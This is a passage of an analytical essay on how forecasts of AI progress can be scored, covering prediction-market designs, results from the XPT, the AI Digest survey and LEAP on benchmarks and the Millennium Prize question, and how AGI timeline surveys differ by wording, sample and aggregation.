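Their evidence isn't independent either. Suppose four experts in a row read the same report, which has an 80% chance of being right. If later participants count the report as four separate pieces of evidence, the forecast rises from 50% to 99.6%, when it should be 80%. The market then pays people as if 99.6% were correct.

The assumption of risk neutrality is a smaller problem. A risk-averse expert would probably move the forecast less than their evidence justifies, but small payments should limit this. The paper leaves risk aversion and the cost of doing research to future work.

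The assumptions about evidence are harder to defend. An expert who forecasts 30% may have found reassuring evidence or may always have been sceptical, and later participants can't tell which. Someone who has tested an unreleased AI system may have nearly decisive evidence, but many others will have nothing to add, so the final forecast may be no better informed than one made much earlier.

The market also needs to enforce its rule of one forecast per person. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) lists this rule among the market's worrying assumptions, though it might turn out not to matter. The paper predicts that such a market would be hard to run without controlling who can join. In an open market, a participant could return under several names and push the final forecast towards their own.

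Nobody seems to have tested this exact design. Lehmann describes two experiments on simpler self-resolving markets, which paid out at the closing price. In the larger one, by Ahlstrom-Vij, people used play money to bet on the share of black balls in an urn. The self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one, but few participants passed a test on the rules, so many may have thought they were in an ordinary market. The other experiment, by Slamka and colleagues, divided 78 people among three self-resolving designs and an ordinary market. The self-resolving markets were slightly less accurate, and none beat chance on yes/no questions.

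### What an organiser can use now

Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these methods yet. Most are so complicated that participants can't see how their answers affect their pay, so the pay gives them little incentive. Simpler methods are easier to test. In a study by Atanasov and colleagues that Lehmann cites, people judged unlikely events more accurately when they were scored against a combined forecast than when they weren't scored, and about as accurately as under ordinary Brier scoring. This suggests that scoring people against even a rough target can make them try harder.

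Matching scores may also help an organiser choose forecasters. In another study, Atanasov and colleagues scored resolved forecasts against the outcomes and unresolved ones against other people's forecasts. The combined scores were better than scores from resolved forecasts alone at predicting which forecasters would be accurate, especially early on, when few questions had resolved. But the forecasters' pay didn't depend on agreeing with each other, so they had no reason to copy.

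Some outcomes can be verified, but only at high expense. Proper scoring rules still reward honest forecasts if the organiser checks a random sample of outcomes. Lehmann makes this point about forecasts of whether scientific studies will replicate. A pool could take forecasts of how an AI system would perform in 20 expensive safety tests, then run two of them, chosen at random, and pay out only on those. Participants wouldn't know which tests would count, so they would have a reason to forecast all 20 honestly.

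### Letting a panel vote

A vote can also turn a matter of judgement into an outcome, as in LEAP's 2026 question about whether most of its panellists will agree that AGI exists. The voters still need a shared definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey defines AGI by comparison with a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote refers to a system that beats the best human performance on most non-physical work tasks. Panellists using different definitions could agree about what AI can do and still vote differently. Somebody would also have to keep the panel going, with new members, until the question closed.

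Participants in a staked pool shouldn't vote on its outcome. Suppose Dev, Eva and Finn vote on whether the AI system reached its milestone. Given their earlier stakes and forecasts, Eva is $7.80 better off if the answer is no, and Finn $9.20. Together they can outvote Dev whatever the system did. Srinivasan and colleagues mention a 2017 proposal by Freeman and others to use separate arbiters and pay them by peer prediction. The arbiters would have no stake in the outcome, but they could still earn more by all voting the same way.

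Even with impartial voters, a forecast of a vote is easy to misread, as happened with the LEAP question about rapid progress that titotal criticised. LEAP's first report, in 2025, originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. titotal pointed out that there were three different questions here:

- How likely is rapid progress?
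- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panellists' most common choice?
- What percentage of panellists will choose "rapid"?

The survey's respondents answered the third question, but a footnote described the second, and the main text reported their answers as if they were about the first.

An expert's best answer to the third question can be far from their own probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. They expect 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. They should answer 23% to the first two questions, but their best answer to the third is 36%, because LEAP scored it by squared error. Under absolute error it would be 20%. If an expert with the same view of the panel gave 23% as their best answer to the third question, they would think rapid progress was only about 4% likely.

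Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way, but at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The corrected report gives 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid", and titotal doubts that this figure can ever be interpreted with confidence. Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP, defended asking about the panel. He argued that a stubborn expert might call progress rapid whatever happened, and that asking experts to predict their colleagues' votes separates their own view from the group's. titotal replied that a single question can't separate the two, because someone who trusts the panel and someone who thinks it votes at random could give the same answer.

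The 2026 question about AGI asks for the probability of a majority vote, not the size of the vote. The median answer, 80%, could come from someone who is 80% sure that AGI will arrive and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who is certain that AGI will arrive but sees a 20% chance that the panellists will never agree that it has.

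## How accurate have scored forecasts of AI milestones been?

There is no staked pool among AI experts. The closest substitutes are contests with prizes, an online survey with a public leaderboard, and LEAP, which pays its panellists and adds prizes for accuracy. Participants could gain from accurate forecasts but had no stake to lose. Their forecasts can still be scored, because the organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers.

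### Early contests and the XPT

Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, set up one of the first contests in 2021, in which forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the following years. Their median forecast for June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was about 13%, but the best model scored about 50%. Their forecasts were also too low on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and slightly too high on a test of whether image classifiers can handle images that have been tampered with.

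The XPT was under way when the MATH result came out, and its participants later underestimated progress on the same benchmark. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that experts and superforecasters assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
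|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities earn Brier scores of 0.16 for the experts and 0.05 for the superforecasters, against 0.75 for saying 50%.

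The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to all 38 questions. They were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology, for example. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also forecast almost twice as much carbon capture from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. The experts expected faster technological change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

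Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those.

The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, which would put it ahead of roughly five people in six if accuracy followed a bell curve. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation. A median can't correct a mistake that most people share, and most of the XPT's participants expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

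### A survey that got most benchmarks right

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey asking people to forecast AI developments in 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results. The 421 respondents, mostly recruited through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, competed for places on a leaderboard. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. The respondents expected advanced AI much sooner than most experts do, so their forecasts are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general expect.

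| Question | Value when survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
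| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was good, but it was much easier for most forecasters than the starting score suggests. The best score was only 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their forecasts after that announcement, so they were predicting a rise from 24% to 40%.

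Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the highest known result for 2025 was 66.3%. It later corrected that result to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error to about 13 percentage points.

Cybench was the clearest miss among the benchmarks. From a few dozen respondents' explanations, Epoch AI thinks some didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, so their forecasts depended on companies' publishing decisions as well as on model capability.

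The revenue forecast was almost half too low, partly because it started from an outdated figure. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and a better figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow to 3.4 times the baseline, or about $16 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

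Even some of the best forecasters underestimated revenue. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, predicted about $17 billion. She later wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on most of the benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI abolished a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer. On a version of the Brier score where 1 is perfect, the three forecasts average 0.743, slightly worse than the 0.75 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. But they were the only ones in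 the survey that asked for a probability, and the results don't support the impression of accuracy that the benchmark forecasts give.

### How LEAP works

LEAP's respondents are much closer to the people an organiser would want in a pool of AI experts. Its first three surveys drew on a panel of 339 experts, made up of highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Each monthly survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it.

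Experts receive about $167 for each survey they complete, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. These payments don't depend on accuracy, but the organisers also offer prizes based on proper scoring rules. Probabilities and single estimates are scored by squared error, and percentiles by a version of absolute error that penalises overestimates and underestimates differently. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top forecasters could encourage extreme forecasts.

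Answering a question in LEAP never lowers a panellist's chance of a prize, so people who know little about a subject have no reason to skip it. In a staked pool, they would expect to lose money and would have a reason to stay out. Several LEAP panellists decline to answer when they have inside information, so the forecasts miss some of the best-informed people. A staked pool might attract them, which would make the forecasts more accurate but could also lead to insider trading.

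### LEAP's first results

By October 2026, enough outcomes were known to compare the panel's forecasts with events for the first time. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, did this for its forecasts and his own in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it more than experts had.

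In the summer of 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best model to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had given a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, so the score exceeded the median forecasts of about three-quarters of them more than three years before 2030.

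The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, were also much too low. Todd forecast a best score of 23% by the end of 2026, which was well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters and the public. The best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Panellists did better at forecasting how much people use AI at work. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The error again came partly from their starting point. Murphy and colleagues had shown them a baseline of 2% from an early version of a study, but a later version implied about 4.1%. Panellists who said 4% were therefore expecting use to double. It grew by only about 40%, but from a higher base than they had been shown, so their forecast was still too low.

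These early results probably make the panel look worse than the final results will. As in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, forecasts of slow progress can fail early, but a forecast for 2030 can't be proved too high before that year. The AI Digest survey is fairer in this respect because all its questions closed on the same date.

Some people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. Two of its authors graded it and found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later raised this to about 75% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, as more data came in. But the scenario described one possible future without giving probabilities, so it can't be given a proper score.

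Kokotajlo also entered the AI Digest survey and finished 41st out of 413. Two colleagues finished 10th and 16th. All three did worst, relative to other forecasters, on benchmarks where they overestimated progress.

### The longest task by the end of 2026

LEAP's question about how long a task AI models can complete with 80% success resolves at the end of December. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. METR published its figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the Forecasting Research Institute closed the survey.

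The question is about the longest task length measured by the end of the year, so the answer can't be below 3 hours 6 minutes. The public's median is already too low, and the experts' median allows for only another 18 minutes of improvement in more than seven months.

The expert median is probably too low, although it looked nearly perfect in May. METR also publishes the length of task that models complete half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says this length doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. If the length that models complete 80% of the time rose at the same pace after May, it would be about 6 hours by the end of 2026, and the expert median would be too low by almost half. Todd had forecast 6 hours and thought in October that this was on track.

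Measurements of AI capabilities have become very uncertain. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks half the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) explains that even its updated collection has relatively few tasks that the newest models fail. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

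The human times are also uncertain, because few people attempt the longest tasks and some tasks have only an estimated time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The speed of doubling changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The task lengths were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error in the human times would multiply or divide them by 2.3. For METR's May figure, that gives a range of about 1.3 to 7 hours.

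LEAP can still score its panellists against whatever number METR publishes. But a panellist who understood AI progress perfectly could score worse than one who better guessed how METR would time its tasks.

### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, and people had solved only one by then.

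On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the other six, the Riemann hypothesis. He had developed the proof with the company's Claude model, and specialists in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified it the next day. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the formal proof is about 17 million lines long and that Alpöge says Claude often "outpaced" him.

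If LEAP counts this as a yes, all forecasts for its three deadlines can be scored. The table gives the lower-quartile, median and upper-quartile expert forecasts from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), with squared errors in brackets.

| Deadline | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% (0.94) | 10% (0.81) | 20% (0.64) |
| End of 2030 | 10% (0.81) | 20% (0.64) | 50% (0.25) |
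| End of 2040 | 30% (0.49) | 60% (0.16) | 81% (0.036) |

A forecaster who said 50% every time would have a squared error of 0.25. The median expert has a lower error only for 2040, and even the upper-quartile expert does much worse than 0.25 for 2027. Superforecasters and the public gave answers similar to the experts'. Todd, who was more optimistic than most panellists about benchmarks, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

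Researchers in an unscored survey expected an even longer wait. In December 2024, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences were asked when AI would solve an open problem of this kind. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054.

The low forecasts went wrong by relying on the history of the prize, when the trend in benchmark scores turned out to be a better guide. Panellists who gave low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Many also thought AI could apply known techniques but couldn't produce the new concepts that such problems require. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about them. Panellists who gave high forecasts cited AI's progress in mathematics competitions and on FrontierMath, and a claim by Google DeepMind's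 chief executive that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

LEAP's rules leave some doubt about when the question will resolve. They require credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial help from AI. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

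The Clay Institute's president has called the announcement of Anthropic's Riemann proof historic, but AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that computer verification alone doesn't satisfy the prize rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the institute won't consider an award until at least two years after publication.

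LEAP's rules don't mention an award, so a clear statement from the institute should be enough. But many panellists with low forecasts had cited the two-year wait as a reason to think 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. If LEAP did wait for the prize, the 2027 question would resolve no, and the median expert's 10% forecast would have a squared error of 0.01 instead of 0.81, even though the mathematics would be the same.

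The five specialists might also doubt that the AI was necessary if a human proof holds up. International Business Times Australia mentions one claimed in a separate study released on the same day. But LEAP's question covers all the problems, and OpenAI had announced a solution to another one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September, so the question now seems very unlikely to resolve as "no" for 2040.

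### A good median can hide bad calibration

The AI Digest survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but that doesn't show that its respondents were well calibrated. Suppose half of them had been sure the score would be between 30% and 34%, and the other half had been sure it would be between 46% and 50%. The median of their best guesses would still have been 40%, even though the actual score was outside everyone's range.

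Testing calibration requires the ranges or probabilities that people gave. LEAP asks for 25th and 75th percentiles, and a well-calibrated forecaster should see the outcome fall between them about half the time. Todd says three of his five forecasts are within his ranges and the other two were much too slow. If he means LEAP's ranges, three out of five is consistent with good calibration, even though his medians were usually too low. But five forecasts are very few, and some of the questions are still open.

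Cotra's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached a combined $100 billion by July. Her median will probably be too low, but the actual figure may well fall between $60 billion and $300 billion, as it should 60% of the time if her forecasts are well calibrated.

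She also listed five things that she was about 80% sure AI wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026. One was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make that forecast look wrong. But she had said in Planned Obsolescence that she expected to get about four of the five right, so one failure is what we would expect if she was well calibrated. Two or three failures would be more of a sign that she was overconfident.

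Individual LEAP experts may give ranges that are too narrow. Murphy and colleagues combined all the experts' forecasts for each question into one distribution. On average, 49% of its variation came from the uncertainty individual experts expressed and 51% from disagreement between them. If the combined distribution is about right, a typical expert is much too confident.

### Many questions can amount to one test

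Suppose a forecaster rightly gives rapid AI progress a 10% chance. They also give a 10% chance to each of ten benchmarks reaching a high score, which will happen only if progress is rapid. If progress turns out to be rapid, all ten questions resolve yes and the forecaster looks very inaccurate, even though only one unlikely thing has happened.

The XPT results could be a milder case of this. If the four AI questions in the tournament had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results. If the same trend drove all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. For the experts, the figures are about 1 in 500 and 8.6%. We can't tell from the four results alone whether the superforecasters were very badly wrong or moderately unlucky.

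Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If the errors on n questions are equally variable and every pair has correlation r, the average error is only as informative as it would be with this many independent questions:

Effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If forecasting errors on different AI benchmarks had a correlation of 0.6, five benchmarks would give about as much information as 1.5 independent questions, and a hundred would give less than 1.7 questions' worth. The actual correlation isn't known, but Epoch AI notes that models' scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are strongly correlated with their scores on the survey's other three benchmarks.

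The Millennium Prize question is an even clearer example, because LEAP will score each panellist on three deadlines, but all three scores depend on a single proof. Someone who was wrong about November 2026 will also get bad scores for 2027 and 2030.

Results from separate years are more informative than results from a single year, because bad luck in one period needn't continue into the next. Forecasters underestimated the MATH result in 2021, the MATH result and three others in 2022, and the FrontierMath result in 2025. These errors are hard to explain by a single surprise. However, the groups of forecasters differed, and the AI Digest's respondents did well on most benchmarks for 2025.

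Asking about different subjects also helps. In the AI Digest survey, respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Someone who thought AI was simply moving faster than people realised might have predicted the first mistake but not the second, so those two questions probably revealed more about the forecasters than a sixth and seventh benchmark would have.

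## What do experts' timeline forecasts say, and how far can they be trusted?

A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050 can't be checked against a result any time soon, unlike a forecast of next year's benchmark score. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts also have no record of predicting AGI by which to judge their calibration. The published dates range from 2030 to 2098, and much of that range comes from differences in how the organisers worded the question, whom they asked and how they combined the answers.

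### The main forecasts

Experts in LEAP's spring 2026 survey gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave the same chance and a median year of 2047.

LEAP's next survey, in May and June, was about risk and produced no new AGI date, but it shows why the panel cares about the speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means one that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years.

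The newest large survey of researchers is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of HLMI: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. The time from the survey to that year has therefore fallen from 45 years to 18.

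Forecasters outside these panels tend to give earlier dates. Half of the AI Digest's respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Anthony's (2020) Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had a median answer of June 2033 in late October 2025. Longterm Wiki lists a March 2026 copy of the question with a median of September 2032. A market of the same name on the betting site Manifold mirrors the question and gives its criteria, which include a two-hour test in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and try to tell it from a person.

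The shortest timelines come from a small survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Yet 52% of the researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

| Group | Asked | Milestone | Median date | Spread |
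|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI that passes a two-hour Turing test and three other tests | 2060 | 2035–2120 (90% range) |
| XPT experts | 2022 | Same | 2046 | 2029–2097 (90% range) |
| Published AI researchers | Dec 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | – |
| Published AI researchers | Dec 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 | – |
| AI Digest respondents | Around end of 2024 | HLMI | 2030 | 90% of respondents said by 2040 |
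| Metaculus users | Oct 2025 | AI that passes a two-hour Turing test and other tests | June 2033 | Oct 2028–June 2045 (middle half) |
| LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039–2065 (middle half) |
| LEAP superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 | – |
| Cybernews researchers | Oct 2026 | AI that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | In 3 to 5 years | 22% said it exists, 4% said never |

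Expert opinion has changed less than it appears from some of these numbers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median expert expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. LEAP's median date is still 2050, although LEAP defines the milestone differently.

### All tasks by 2042, all occupations by 2098

The largest gap in the table is between two answers from the same survey. Researchers predicted that machines could do every task by 2042, but every occupation only by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. According to Portfolio, the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may be part of the reason.

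The gap between the task and occupation dates has shrunk to 56 years. Slides titled *Thousand Authors* give occupation dates of 2164 for the 2022 survey and 2116 for the 2023 survey, 104 and 69 years after the task dates. But the answers are still inconsistent. The 2024 researchers also expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, 12 years after machines could do every task better than people. They probably answered each question based on what it brought to mind, without checking that their answers were consistent.

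A survey of XPT participants after the tournament shows the effect of a definition more clearly, because the same people answered questions using two different definitions. The 78 superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as profoundly. They gave a 3.8% chance that "transformative AI", defined as AI that makes world output grow by more than 15% in a year, would arrive by then.

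Forecasts also differ in whether they predict what AI will be able to do or what people will use it for. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but only a 50% chance that it will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of reaching that level. The forecast date for AI taking over office work could therefore be in the 2030s or the 2040s, depending on which of the two is meant.

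### Asking for a year or for a probability

LEAP's forecast of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, the median expert gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2057, so a newspaper that quotes 2050 without the condition gives a date that is too early.

The XPT asked about AI in both ways. Asked for a year, superforecasters said 2060 for a system that passes the four tests. The XPT also asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by certain years that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 20.5% for 2050 and 74.8% for 2100. A straight line between those two answers reaches 50% in about 2077. For experts, the corresponding years are 2046 and 2056. The two milestones are different, so the question format may explain only part of these gaps.

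The format of a question can greatly change forecasters' answers when probabilities are small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the same institute. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 750,000 times lower when they gave odds of "1 in X" and were shown examples of unlikely events. Forecasts of AGI by next year might involve probabilities this small, though forecasts of AGI by 2050 don't.

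### Who answered

The AI Digest and AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at nearly the same time and with nearly the same definition, but their median forecasts are 12 years apart. Most of that difference probably comes from recruitment, because the AI Digest mainly reached its own followers, while AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues.

AI Impacts' sample also has gaps. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after the authors removed people they had invited by mistake. The authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. If people who work on the most capable systems expect HLMI sooner, 2042 is later than the field as a whole expects. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that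 such surveys attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

A more serious problem is that some medians come from very few people. In the XPT, the median AI expert gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The later survey asked more of the AI experts the same question, and their median was 5%. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute show that the first figure came from five people and the second from 23. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion, which may explain some of the drop. But the superforecasters' answers barely changed, from 2.75% to 3%, so the five experts who chose to forecast this question in the tournament were probably unusual. The XPT's AI experts also gave a median 46% chance that Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists, again based on five people.

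A forecaster's professional label is a poor guide to their timeline. In 2022 the XPT's superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than its experts did, but in 2026 LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than its experts did. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop* describes a survey of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public on how fast AI would progress by 2030. The groups' answers were fairly similar, but people within each group disagreed widely. An organiser who recruited equal numbers from every profession could therefore still end up with a pool skewed towards early or late timelines.

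### The median expert and the average expert

The same experts' answers can produce different forecasts depending on how they are combined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports that researchers in the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* (Grilo, 2025) cites Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the surveys, in which the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

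Two of Adamczewski's choices account for most of the change. He combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations, because previous reports had kept them separate and the media had mostly repeated the earlier dates. He also took the median of the experts' probabilities at each date, whereas the original analysis used the average. He changed the curves fitted to each person's answers too, but this made little difference.

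Experts' answers vary so widely that the choice between the average and the median can matter a lot. For automation by 2048, a quarter of experts gave a chance below 1% and a quarter gave more than 60%. With those quartiles and a median of 20%, the average must be between about 20% and 45%. For 2103, the quartiles were 25% and 100%, so the average must be between about 51% and 76%, below the median of 80%. The average therefore makes both an early date and a very late one look more likely than the median does.

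Adamczewski is unsure which method is better. He chose the median because it gives the same result whether he combines probabilities for a given year or years for a given probability. But the median can fail to reflect the views of a large minority. If 51 experts were certain that AGI would not arrive by 2035 and 49 were certain that it would, the median probability would be 0% and the average would be 49%. The average would be more useful to a government deciding how much to prepare for early AGI.

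Neither method can correct bad answers. A commenter on Grilo's post noticed that a quarter of the experts were completely certain of full automation by 2103, and doubted that they were really experts. Grilo agreed that they were overconfident. Adamczewski recommends always publishing two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a single year.

### Does short-run accuracy favour one camp?

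If people with short timelines were also better at forecasting next year's results, an organiser could use scores on those forecasts to choose between long-run views. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 had an average score of −0.014 on the five benchmarks, and everyone else averaged 0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI found the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

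However, this test was narrow because the survey compared people who expected HLMI very soon with people who mostly expected it in the 2030s. Nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so only about a fifth of the later group had longer timelines. Hardly anyone in the survey shared the median LEAP expert's view.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result, and more than a third did. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, which is almost perfect calibration. For AI companies' revenue, only 58% of the ranges did. Respondents were well calibrated on benchmarks but not on revenue in the same year, so their calibration on benchmarks is weak evidence that a forecast of HLMI five or fifteen years ahead is reliable.

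The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This is weak evidence about whose timelines to trust, because someone can expect AGI soon and think it will be safe, and many of the resolved questions were not about AI. On the AI questions alone, the experts, who had shorter timelines than the superforecasters, gave much higher probabilities to what happened.

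Recent results also favour people who expected fast progress. Todd finds that, for the most part, only AI company leaders were too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that what the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on output or employment by now.

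That combination is awkward for both camps, because much of their disagreement is about what benchmark scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that advanced AI is decades away. Someone can share Lifland's view of how fast benchmark scores will rise and still agree with Erdil, if they think the scores are a poor measure of progress towards HLMI. The tasks in RE-Bench, for example, are tidy and give quick feedback, but real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

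Suppose someone with short timelines gives a 60% chance that an AI system will reach a high score on a benchmark, and someone with long timelines gives 50%. If a system reaches that score, an observer who had thought the two views equally likely should become only 55% confident in the first. Ten independent results like that would raise the figure to 86%, but benchmark scores tend to rise together, so ten actual results would usually provide weaker evidence.

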